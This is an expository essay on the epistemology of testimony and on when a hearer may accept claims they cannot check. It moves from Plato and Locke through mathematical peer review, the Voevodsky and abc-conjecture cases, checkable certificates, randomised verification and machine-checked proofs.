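# Testimony and direct verification: accepting claims the hearer cannot check

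## Being told and checking for oneself

In philosophy, testimony is a source's statement that something is so, made to a hearer who may believe it on that basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that the word covers every case of one person telling another something, not just evidence in court. A passer-by who gives the time, a doctor who names an illness and a mother who tells her son his date of birth are all testifying. The epistemology of testimony is the branch of the theory of knowledge that studies when and why hearers may reasonably believe such statements. Its oldest starting point is the contrast between seeing something for oneself and only hearing about it from others.

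Plato drew that contrast in two dialogues of the fourth century BC. In the *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet for a slave boy who has never studied geometry. He asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be, and the boy says four feet. Socrates extends the drawing, and the boy counts and finds that four-foot sides give sixteen square feet, not eight. The boy then tries three feet, gets nine, and admits that he does not know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together in a block and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains half of each original square, or two square feet from each of the four, which makes eight. Its side, the length they were looking for, is therefore the diagonal of the original square.

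Socrates asks leading questions, and the boy mostly says yes, but the boy does not need to trust him. He can see the drawing for himself, and the halves would add up to eight even if Socrates were a notorious liar. The boy has to take only the name on trust. Socrates tells him that learned people call this line the diagonal, which he could not have worked out from the figure. According to Plato, the boy so far has only true opinions, stirred up as if in a dream, and would need to go over the same questions many times in different forms before he knew the matter as well as anyone.

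In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes Athenian jurymen listening to speeches about a robbery, timed by a water-clock. If the speakers persuade them and the verdict is correct, the jurymen hold a true opinion about something that a person can know only by having seen it. Socrates concludes that they have judged without knowledge, though "rightly persuaded" (in Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation). He wants the example to show that knowledge must be more than true opinion.

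His reasons conflict, as the classicist Myles Burnyeat noticed. A longer trial might have given the jurymen knowledge if the obstacle was the water-clock, but no trial could be long enough if they needed to have been there. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, tries to resolve the conflict by arguing that Plato demands eyewitness knowledge only for some facts, and that the jurymen's more general failing is that their verdict comes from the speakers' skill and not from any ability of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* offers a simpler reading, on which the jurymen's belief is true only by accident.

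If Nawar's reading is right, the example is less damaging to testimony than it first looks. Athenian jurors sat in their hundreds, heard long set speeches, and had no chance to question the litigants in detail or to deliberate together. A hearer who can ask questions, compare accounts and take a day to think still depends on the report, but is not passive in the way those jurors were. Nawar grants that a modern reader would say that a juror who weighs evidence uses his own powers.

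John Locke was harsher, arguing in his *Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) that other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. He compares them to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the receiver tries to use it. Locke has in mind people who repeat Aristotle without following his reasons, and the complaint is fair against them. A pupil who memorises "take the diagonal" without the drawing cannot answer a stranger who confidently tells him that the answer is three feet.

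Locke's rule would be ruinous if people applied it to everything they believe. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes a list by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady of things that many people accept without having checked: how babies are born, how the blood circulates, the geography of the world, the laws of their own country, the immense distance of the stars. Nobody can date their own birth from memory. Even if we follow Locke and don't call these beliefs knowledge, some are still far more reasonable than others, and his rule does not help us tell which.

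### What checking and trusting involve

Direct verification means establishing a claim by inspecting the proof, the evidence or the object oneself, without relying on the source's word. Mathematical proof is the usual model, since a proof gives every reason for its conclusion in a form that a competent reader can follow. A claim is checkable for a particular hearer if she could verify it with the time, skill and access she has. Anyone who can draw the figure can check the slave boy's result in Plato's *Meno*, while perhaps a few dozen people can check a new theorem in number theory.

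Philosophers have argued over what counts as testimony. Coady required that the statement be evidence for what it asserts, that the speaker be competent to make it, and that it bear on a question someone needs settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry on testimony reports the objection that a man who is wildly unreliable on the subject and announces that human beings spontaneously combust all the time has surely testified, even though his statement is no evidence. The broader usage, which counts his statement as testimony, is better here because the hearer wants to find out whether a statement is worth anything as evidence, and it would be odd to settle that by definition.

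A source can be an institution, a document or a machine as well as a single person. The same entry describes a report by the United Nations Population Commission that combines trends from North, Central and South America. Different members had worked on different regions, so before the report came out, no single member believed the combined claim or had grounds for it. The commission still seems to have testified to it.

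Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. A jury can be justified in believing an innocent person guilty if the evidence is strong but misleading, while a gambler's lucky guess is unjustified even though it is right. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or its source, and it removes justification unless the hearer can answer it. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), you spoon white crystals into your coffee from a bowl marked "sugar", reasonably believing they are sugar, and then discover at the first sip that they are salt.

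The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that the philosopher John Pollock separated two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells a well-known story that can illustrate both. You see a man you take to be Tom Grabit slip a library book under his coat. Suppose Tom's mother then tells you that Tom was abroad that day, which rebuts your belief, and that his identical twin was in the library, which undercuts your identification of him by sight. You should now give the belief up. But if you then learn that Mrs Grabit is a compulsive liar and that there is no twin, you may go back to believing what you saw.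 Non-reductionists and reductionists about testimony mainly disagree over whether the absence of defeaters is enough to justify believing a stranger, or whether the hearer also needs positive reasons for trust.

A hearer hopes that a source is reliable, meaning that a large share of its claims of the relevant kind are true. Reliability has two parts, sincerity and competence, which Fricker (1994) separates in *Against Gullibility*. A speaker is sincere if she believes what she knowingly asserts. She is competent on a question if any answer she sincerely asserted would be true. Fricker assesses both for one utterance at a time, because a hearer may be able to tell that a habitual liar is being honest on a particular occasion. Reliability in the wider sense depends on how the two combine over many occasions. Suppose a witness speaks sincerely nine times in ten, and is right nine times in ten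 when she does. Then 81 of every 100 statements will be both honest and correct, and a few of her lies may also be true by luck.

A speaker's honesty and competence are worth judging separately because they fail in different ways. A liar has something to hide and may give it away, but an honest witness with bad eyesight will pass any test of character while being wrong about the colour of the car.

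### Ways a claim can be out of reach

In Burnyeat's puzzle, the jurymen cannot check what they are told for two separate reasons: they have too little time, and the event is over. There are at least five other obstacles to checking a claim. It is useful to distinguish them because each leaves the hearer something different to examine, whether the source, the reasoning, neighbouring claims, or what happens later.

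The most common obstacle to checking a claim is the time and effort it takes. A driver in a strange town who asks a pedestrian for the nearest petrol station could verify the answer by driving down every street, but she asked to avoid doing that. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry generalises the point, saying that hearers cannot seriously check a speaker's reliability or sincerity within the normal limits of a conversation. It adds that they still have some evidence. The driver may notice whether the pedestrian seems to know the area, and in five minutes she will find out whether the directions led to a petrol station. Hearers can also check a sample of what they are told. A reader who cannot verify a whole atlas can verify the page that shows his own district, and if that page is full of mistakes, he has good reason to doubt the rest.

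Sometimes a hearer can see the evidence but cannot interpret it. In an example from the current Stanford Encyclopedia entry, one person warns another to avoid a plant they can both see because it is Pacific poison oak. The warning carries more weight from a botanist who studies that species than from a neighbour who knows a little about plants, so the hearer can ask who identified it, and can ask a second botanist. He may also be able to check part of the reasoning. If the botanist points out that the leaflets grow in threes, he can count them, though he does not know how many harmless plants share the feature. He could easily settle the question by rubbing a leaf on his arm, but the test is not worth the risk of a rash.

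The direct evidence for a claim about a past event may be gone by the time anyone checks it. If a driver says that the light was green when he entered a junction, nobody can go back and look, but there may be skid marks, a second driver, or a record of how the lights were timed. If he also says that he was driving at thirty miles an hour, the skid marks can contradict him. Such evidence can be used to check other claims that would probably be true if his story were true. If those claims repeatedly turn out to be false, his claim about the light becomes less credible.

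Withheld evidence is different because it still exists. Suppose an employer tells a rejected applicant that three other people did better on the written test, but declines to show her the scores. She can ask whether the refusal has an innocent explanation, such as the other candidates' privacy, and whether the employer would show the papers to someone bound to keep them confidential. She can also ask to see her own paper, which would let her check a related claim and is hard to refuse on grounds of other people's privacy. If the employer refuses all these requests, the refusals themselves become a reason for doubt. That reason is weak if he treats all applicants alike, but stronger if he has shown the scores to everyone except her.

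Claims about the future become checkable with time. If a heating engineer says that an old boiler will last another winter, the household will know by spring whether he was right, but it must decide in October whether to replace the boiler. A note to the 1921 translation of the *Theaetetus* records a Greek proverb in which someone asks a man leading the way across a river whether the water is deep, and he replies that the event itself will show. His answer is true, but it doesn't help someone who cannot swim and must decide whether to cross. Before deciding about the boiler, the household can check how the engineer's earlier predictions turned out and examine his reasons for this one. If he says that the heat exchanger is sound, for example, a second engineer can open the casing and look.

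When a patient says that her tooth hurts, she alone has access to the pain, and waiting will not change that. She is about as competent as anyone could be to judge whether she is in pain, so any doubt is mainly about her sincerity. Competence varies by topic, and friends are usually reliable about which music they like but often much less so about politics. Similarly, the patient may be quite wrong about which tooth is causing the pain. The dentist can investigate that by tapping the teeth and taking an X-ray, and he can see whether she chews on the other side, but he cannot inspect the pain itself. A clear X-ray does not show that she is lying, because some pains come with nothing visible on an X-ray.

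Finally, some claims are about things that nobody can observe. A friend says, "You would have been miserable if you had stayed in that job." You did not stay, so neither of you can ever observe how you would have felt. A report usually originates with someone who saw or felt the thing, as with the toothache, and the hearer has to judge whether it was passed on accurately. The friend's claim, however, rests only on reasoning. The hearer should therefore ask for that reasoning and can check parts of it, such as what became of the colleagues who did stay, or whether the manager everyone hated left a month later. If the friend can give no reasons, his confidence adds very little, however honest he is and however often he has been right about things he could see.

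Real claims often fall under several of these descriptions at once. A surgeon's forecast of a patient's recovery needs expertise to assess and also concerns the future. The reason a claim can't be checked can also change. Papers that a company withholds this year may be destroyed by next year, and nobody had access to the far side of the Moon until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959. A hearer who says only "I can't check that" leaves out the reason, which determines what she can examine instead. The dentist relies on an X-ray and the driver on how a pedestrian looks, and neither has inspected the claim itself. What can replace inspection when it is impossible, and how much belief can the replacement support?

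## Proofs that people check

Inspection works best in mathematics, and Euclid's short proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how much it can achieve. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together, add 1, and call the result N. The smallest number above 1 that divides N must be prime, because any smaller divisor of it, other than 1, would also divide N. But no prime on the list divides N, since each leaves a remainder of 1. So this prime is missing from the list. The same steps work for any finite list, so no finite list contains every prime.

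A reader who has followed those lines has all the grounds for the conclusion and doesn't need to trust Euclid, just as Plato's slave boy didn't need to trust Socrates. She can also handle cases that would confuse someone who had only heard about the proof. For example, if the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, then N is 30,031, which is 59 times 509 and so is not prime. Someone who half remembers the proof as "multiply the primes, add one, and you get a new prime" will think something has gone wrong, but the reader who followed it will see that 59 is a prime missing from the list.

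Suppose a teacher tells a pupil only that Euclid proved there are infinitely many primes. The pupil has a good reason to believe it, but its strength depends on how reliable the teacher and Euclid are. She couldn't check the claim by listing primes, because she would never finish.

### Transferability

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without needing to know how the author arrived at them or whether the author is reliable. Euclid's proof has this property and the teacher's report lacks it. An expert who reads the sentence "Euclid proved it" learns nothing about primes unless she trusts whoever wrote it.

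Easwaran introduced the idea to answer a puzzle raised by the philosopher Don Fallis. Mathematicians accept some enormous proofs that almost certainly contain mistakes. One example is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. Dozens of people wrote its roughly 10,000 pages, and no single person has followed all of it. Yet mathematicians do not accept the result of a randomised test as a proof, even though such a test can be made far less likely to mislead than these enormous proofs.

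The Miller–Rabin test for primes is the standard example. To test a large number n, the mathematician picks a smaller number at random and does a quick calculation with it, which n either passes or fails. A prime always passes, but if n is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers would make it fail. The probability that a non-prime passes is therefore at most 1/4 for one trial and (1/4)^k for k trials, which is less than one in a billion after fifteen trials. Fallis argued that if mathematicians only wanted certainty, they should prefer this test to many of the proofs they publish.

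Easwaran replies that the person who runs the test knows that she chose the numbers at random, but her readers do not. She can publish the numbers and her calculations, and readers can confirm every calculation. But if n is not prime, up to a quarter of the numbers smaller than n might fail to show it, so a dishonest author could often find a hundred of these and print only those. Making everyone use the same list, such as successive digits of π, would not help, because an author with some freedom over which n to test could look for a non-prime n that passes the test with that list.

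The reader can rerun the test with her own random numbers. Easwaran says that she then has new evidence rather than the author's argument, and that the test is reproducible, like a laboratory experiment, but not transferable. Jackson (2009) objected in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that randomised arguments do transfer on any suitable definition. Fallis replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the benefits of transferability do not explain why mathematicians reject such proofs completely. For a hearer deciding what to believe, the difference between reproducibility and transferability is small when a rerun takes seconds, since either way she stops depending on the author's word, but it is much larger when the experiment needs a space telescope. Easwaran claims only that mathematicians do insist on transferability, and leaves open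 whether they should.

An accepted proof may not give readers everything they need, because they may have to find and repair a broken step themselves. D'Alessandro points out in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* that mathematicians knowingly accept proofs with serious errors if experts can repair them by existing methods. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, contained gaps and some incorrect statements. Several groups spent years working out the details, and Perelman still got the credit for the proof. D'Alessandro concludes that an acceptable proof need only be correctable, which seems right as a description of what journals print.

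Transferability is also a claim about what an expert could do, and Easwaran grants that she often doesn't do it. A topologist who reduces her problem to one in algebra may look up the answer. In his view, what matters is that she doesn't have to take any particular step on trust. It is still unclear how many of the steps anyone checks.

### What referees do

When a mathematician submits a paper, the journal's editors ask a referee to judge whether it is correct. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, the sociologist Greiffenhagen (2024) conducted 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and collected 100 referees' technical reports along with shorter opinions and emails. Usually only one referee checks a paper. The interviewees said checking a paper took them eight to ten hours on average, though one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks.

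Referees rarely read line by line. They look for the point where the difficulty has to be, and one interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 to find it. They also slow down where a result looks too strong for its methods or the writing suddenly becomes careless, and they skim what seems plausible. One referee carefully read the first part of a 34-page paper and then "simply believed the second part".

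This is a sensible way to spend ten hours, since an expert usually knows better than a beginner where to look for errors. But it is bad at catching mistakes in steps that look routine. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they seldom found an error that destroyed a result. Much more often, they met a step they could not follow and could not tell whether the author had left something out or they had missed something obvious. One referee admitted in a second-round report to no longer knowing why a step had seemed wrong.

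The best-known case of a referee finding a real error is Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced the proof in 1993. One of the referees, Nick Katz, kept emailing him questions, which Wiles answered easily until he reached one he could not answer. Katz had already attended a course of lectures in which Wiles explained the proof, and had not noticed the error. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) recounts that Wiles needed the help of his former student Richard Taylor to complete a valid proof, which appeared in 1995 and which software has now checked down to the axioms.

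Katz's failure in the lecture room suggests that an expert who has "seen" a proof may not have checked it. He was as competent there as he was later at his desk. The difference was presumably that a referee has to stop at each step and ask why it holds, while a listener can follow the speaker without doing so.

Checking continues after publication. Greiffenhagen found that people usually discover mistakes when they try to use a result, and that authors catch more of their own errors than anyone else does. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses may never be found. His interviewees mostly talked about highly ranked journals, and several thought that refereeing at lesser ones barely happened, so the average paper is probably checked less carefully. They still trusted refereed papers more than unrefereed ones. One said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty", which seems about right if one referee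 spends ten hours on a paper.

Many mathematicians therefore will not build on an unchecked result until a number of experts say they have checked it, as Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2021) observe in *The role of testimony in mathematics*. They argue that this caution makes sense because experts check in different ways, depending on what they know and prefer, so each further expert who finds no error makes a substantial error less likely. Their argument fits earlier interviews in which Line Andersen asked seven mathematicians how they refereed. The mathematicians compared each part of a proof with what they already knew, and usually went line by line only through the parts that surprised them. A geometer and an algebraist may be surprised by different parts, so together they will read more of the proof closely than either would alone.

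In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, De Toffoli (2021) agrees that more checks help but doubts that they are independent in practice. Five people who learned the subject from the same lecture notes may all accept the same bad step. It matters who checked a proof and whom they relied on, as well as how many people checked it.

### When the author's name does the work

Referees know who wrote the paper, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees admitted that this affects how closely they read. They trust established authors more than people who have just finished a doctorate. But they become more careful when an author works outside his usual field, and some authors have a reputation for sloppiness.

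*How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, describes several studies of whether mathematicians accept proofs on trust. In a survey of 118 research mathematicians, 72% agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to believe a proof correct because an academic journal had published it. 83% said it was not uncommon, when they read a proof in a respected journal, for them to be very confident in it because they trusted the author. Of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% agreed with a similar statement about manuscripts under review and 41% disagreed. Someone who does this twice a year could honestly call it "not uncommon", so the answers show that the habit is widespread but not how much of anyone's work depends on it.

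Not all mathematicians check published proofs. In interviews with nine successful mathematicians, one said she would be "psychologically disabled" from using a result if she could not follow its proof, even if someone she respected immensely believed the result. Another said he did not try to determine whether a published proof was correct, because he assumed that proofs in journals were.

Researchers tested whether an author's name changes how persuasive an argument seems. They asked 190 mathematicians to rate, from 0 to 100, an argument that was suggestive but not a proof. They told half of the mathematicians that it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a famous analyst, and gave the other half no name. The Littlewood group's ratings averaged more than 17 points higher, and a later study found the same effect. When the researchers used actual proofs instead, the name made no difference.

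This is what one would expect if a proof supplies its own grounds for belief, while a weaker argument leaves readers to rely partly on the author's reputation. Weber and colleagues caution, however, that the proofs in the experiment may have been so simple that readers had no need to consider who wrote them. A reader who cannot work through every step of a long, technical proof has the same reason to rely on the author's name as the readers of Littlewood's argument had.

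From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied a paper by Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the subject at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky did not discover until then that the proof of a key lemma, an intermediate result on which the rest depended, was mistaken, and that the lemma could not be saved as he had stated it. He proved a weaker, more complicated version that was enough for all the applications and published the corrected argument in 2006.

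Voevodsky (2014), in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, did not think this was an accident. He wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, is "hardly ever checked in detail". The experience helped turn him towards verifying proofs by computer.

The seminars are worrying because an outsider in 1998 who asked how many experts had read the paper could easily have mistaken that impressive number for the number who had checked the lemma. Each group may well have assumed that another had checked it. Still, people who trusted Voevodsky did not go badly wrong, because the applications survived. His reputation was a good guide to whether his theory would hold up, though a poor one to whether this particular lemma was true.

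### The dispute over the abc conjecture

In August 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factors and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. But for 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so d is only 6. The conjecture, as stated in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012), limits such exceptions. For any number ε greater than zero, c is larger than d raised to the power 1 + ε in only finitely many cases.

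Mochizuki's papers were long and relied on concepts he had invented, which other number theorists did not know. Weber and colleagues quote a science writer's remark that mathematicians might have dismissed the work as a crank's if he had not already produced strong results. His reputation therefore got him a hearing that a stranger would not have had. Unlike Voevodsky, however, he did not also gain general acceptance, probably because his argument did not resemble anything that readers already knew to be correct.

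Three months after the announcement, O'Neil argued that nobody had yet proved the conjecture. In her view, a person who claims a proof must convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves. This goes too far if it means that an argument becomes valid only when people accept it, since Euclid's steps would follow from one another even if nobody else had read them. But it is hard to fault as a rule about who should do the explaining, because an author with a new theory can produce pages faster than anyone else can learn to read them.

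The German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix later wrote notes arguing that Mochizuki's papers did not contain a proof. A refereed journal published the papers in 2021, but Mochizuki was its chief editor, which made publication weaker evidence than usual. In 2023, Greiffenhagen wrote that some mathematicians believed the proof, others thought it flawed, and many suspended judgement.

Some of Mochizuki's defenders have said that his critics do not understand the work because hardly anyone has the right training. De Toffoli's definition of a proof allows for this, since it requires that suitably trained people could grasp the argument but accepts that the author may, at a given moment, be the only such person. An outsider cannot distinguish a correct proof that nobody else can yet read from a faulty one that its author cannot explain, but can still ask whether people who put in the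 time come away convinced, and whether they can then convince others without sending them back to the author. By that standard, a non-specialist in 2023 had no good reason to count the conjecture as proved, and even less to be sure that Mochizuki was wrong. Suspending judgement, as many number theorists did, was sensible.

### Whether hearsay can give knowledge of a theorem

Mathematicians who build on results they have not checked usually say that they know those results. Some philosophers would disagree. *In the Margins* (Longworth 2015) cites Immanuel Kant and Bernard Williams for the view that testimony cannot give mathematical knowledge, even if it gives knowledge of other things. A sceptic may say that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning that it does not rest on experience, whereas hearing somebody speak is an experience. She may also say that to know a theorem is just to possess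 a proof of it, or that mathematics is equally open to everyone, so nobody can be an expert on whom others should rely.

Longworth replies that the sceptic must say where testimony stops providing knowledge, and why it stops there. If she cannot explain why testimony fails only for mathematics, her doubts will apply to everything else that people learn from each other. That boundary is hard to draw. Suppose an engineer tells you that a beam will carry two tonnes. If you can know this because she told you, it would be odd if you could not also know, on her word, the result of the multiplication she used to work it out.

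He also suggests that the sceptic may be confusing knowledge with other things worth having. Someone who has followed Euclid's proof understands why there are infinitely many primes and could adapt the reasoning to a new problem, unlike someone who has only been told the result. But the second person may still know that the result is true. Locke's complaint about people who repeat Aristotle is much more convincing as a complaint about missing understanding. Perhaps knowledge gained from testimony is not a priori, although the philosopher Tyler Burge has argued that it can be.

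Scepticism would also rule out much mathematical knowledge. If nobody can know a theorem without going through its proof, then nobody knows the classification of finite simple groups, including the people who proved it. A mathematician would not even know her own theorem if it depended on a paper she had not read. The sceptic can accept all this, but then much of modern mathematics proceeds without knowledge in her sense.

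Longworth's test case is Fermat. In about 1637 Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof of his Last Theorem, but that the margin was too small to hold it. Could a reader have known on Fermat's word that the theorem was true, before Wiles proved it? Most of Fermat's marginal claims turned out to be right. But in 1640 he conjectured that every number of a certain form, beginning 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, is prime, and later said he had a proof. In 1732 Leonhard Euler showed that the next number, 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641 and so is not prime.

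Longworth treats this as slight fallibility and points out that we do not demand infallible sources elsewhere. That seems too generous, because Fermat had claimed to have an unseen proof of a general statement about whole numbers, and the statement was false. His note in the margin was the same kind of claim.

Longworth takes more seriously the possibility that Fermat never had a proof of the Last Theorem. In later letters Fermat challenged others only with the cases n = 3 and n = 4, and he never mentions the general theorem again in his surviving papers. If he did not know that the theorem was true, it is doubtful that anyone could have learned it from him. But the fault would then lie with Fermat, and a speaker's ignorance could equally undermine a claim about buried treasure. It gives us no reason to doubt a number theorist who had worked through Wiles's proof and told a friend in 1996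 that the theorem was true.

De Toffoli separates justified belief in a theorem from mathematical justification, while the sceptic treats them as one. A person may be justified in believing a theorem, and may even know it, because a reliable source told her. To be mathematically justified, she must also have an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts. She must be able to present it and answer challenges, and be willing to give up any step she cannot defend. These requirements apply both to students doing their first geometry exercises and to Wiles.

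Meeting the demand does not guarantee being right. In 1910 Max Dehn published an argument for a lemma about three-dimensional spaces, and others used the lemma to prove many further results. Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in the argument in 1929, and nobody published a correct proof until 1957. De Toffoli holds that Dehn was justified in the meantime, since he had submitted his argument to competent critics and they had accepted it. By contrast, a student in 1958 who had only heard of the new proof had good reason to believe the lemma but could not defend it.

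To show why mathematicians insist on a defence, De Toffoli imagines Gianna, who has an extremely reliable knack for stating mathematical truths but cannot say how she does it. People who know her track record, which may be better than anyone's, may be justified in believing her. De Toffoli still calls her knack "hopeless", a term from the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg, because nobody can detect and correct its errors.

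That is a little too strong, because other people can sometimes test the announcements. Euler refuted Fermat's claim about primes by finding a divisor, without seeing Fermat's reasoning. But a counterexample shows only that a claim is false. Voevodsky had written out his argument, so he could trace the mistake to a single lemma, replace it, and check that the later results still followed. If Gianna is wrong about one theorem, she has no lemma to replace, and her listeners cannot tell which of her other theorems to doubt.

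## Certificates and machine-checked proofs

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne behaved rather like De Toffoli's Gianna. He announced, without giving an argument, that 2^67 − 1 is prime. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that he was wrong, by a long calculation that can prove a number has smaller divisors without finding any of them. Anyone who doubted Lucas had to trust his arithmetic or do it all again. Then in 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole produced the divisors:

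2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to a popular story, Cole spent three years of Sundays looking for the factors. A reader can check the equation with a pencil in under an hour, since multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. If the answer is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, Mersenne was wrong, and it doesn't matter how Cole found the factors or whether he was honest.

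Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate. It lets a hearer quickly check a claim she might never have been able to establish herself, but she needs to be clear about which claim it supports. Cole's equation proves that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but it does not prove that his two factors are, although they are. In the Miller–Rabin test, a single number that makes n fail is a certificate that n is not prime, but no list of passes certifies that n is prime. Primes have short certificates of another kind, as Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975, but these take more ingenuity than a multiplication.

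### Checking an answer with coin tosses

Sometimes the source gives only an answer, and the hearer has to find a way to test it with little work. Matrix multiplication is an example. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply A by B, you pair each row of A with each column of B, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. For two grids with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a stranger gives you a third grid, C, and says that it is the product. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test that claim without repeating the work.

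The checker tosses a coin for each column of C and records the outcomes as a list r of 0s and 1s. The checker then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is the product of A and B, the two answers must agree, so any disagreement proves that C is wrong. On the large grids, one trial takes about three million steps.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the stranger has written 51 instead of 50. If both coins give 1, then B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). The stranger's grid gives (41, 94), so you catch the mistake. If the coins give 1 and then 0, both calculations give (19, 43) and you miss it. The mistake is in the second column, so you catch it exactly when the second coin gives 1.

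The same reasoning covers grids of any size. Let D be the difference AB − C, and suppose that its entry d in row i and column j is not zero. The stranger passes only if every number in D times r is zero, including the i-th. Suppose all the coins except the j-th have been tossed. The other columns contribute a fixed amount s to the i-th number, which will be s if the last coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. These totals differ, so at most one of them is zero. A false product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent trials with probability at most 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. The twenty trials take about 60 million steps instead of a billion multiplications.

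This bound holds however cunning the stranger is, as long as he commits to C before you toss the coins. If he knew in advance how the coins would land, he could put his errors where you would multiply by 0. As with the Miller–Rabin test, a third person who doubts your result should toss her own coins.

In the 1980s computer scientists asked how much more a hearer could check if she could question the source. In an interactive proof, she asks unpredictable questions and accepts or rejects the claim based on the answers. A source can almost always convince her of a true claim, but has at most a small chance of convincing her of a false one, however clever the source is. Suppose a man who cannot tell red from green holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that their colours differ. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows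 them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such questioning works for every problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the solution would be far too long for the hearer to follow. But the claim must have the right structure, and nobody knows, for example, how to question a driver about a traffic light so that a lie would be caught half the time.

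### Proofs too long to read

For most theorems, the only known certificate is the proof, and some proofs are too long for a person to check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. They reduced all possible maps to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked in about 1,200 hours.

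In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could survey all of it. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, whose reputation grows until people accept results merely because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought that appealing to the computer was much the same. He argued that we may have excellent evidence that the computer is reliable, but that this evidence comes from experience, as it does in physics.

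Paul Teller answered in "Computer Proof" (1980) that being able to survey a proof matters only because surveying is how we check it. An argument that no one can survey may still be a proof, and a computer gives us another way to check it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that the reliance on experience was not new. Anyone who accepts the result of a long sum assumes that whoever did it calculated correctly, even if she did it herself.

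Detlefsen and Luker seem right that the difference is one of degree, but the degree mattered in 1976. Appel and Haken wrote their programs for this one problem, so the programs had no track record, and the rest of the proof was hardly easier to check. When Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to read the proof in the 1990s, they gave up and constructed a simpler one, which also needed a computer. They reported that, as far as they knew, nobody had fully verified the part of Appel and Haken's proof that was meant to be checked by hand.

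Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner dealt with both problems in 2005 by giving a formal proof of the theorem. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that checking a formal proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic takes too many steps to be practical by hand. Gonthier's proof is no easier to survey than Appel and Haken's, but instead of trusting a program that two people wrote for one theorem, a reader can rely on a general-purpose checker that others have used, tried to break and repaired while working on different mathematics.

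Thomas Hales took up formal proof because of his own trouble with referees. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. He submitted about 300 pages of text and gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned a panel of twelve referees instead of the usual one. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it completely. The journal published the paper in 2005.

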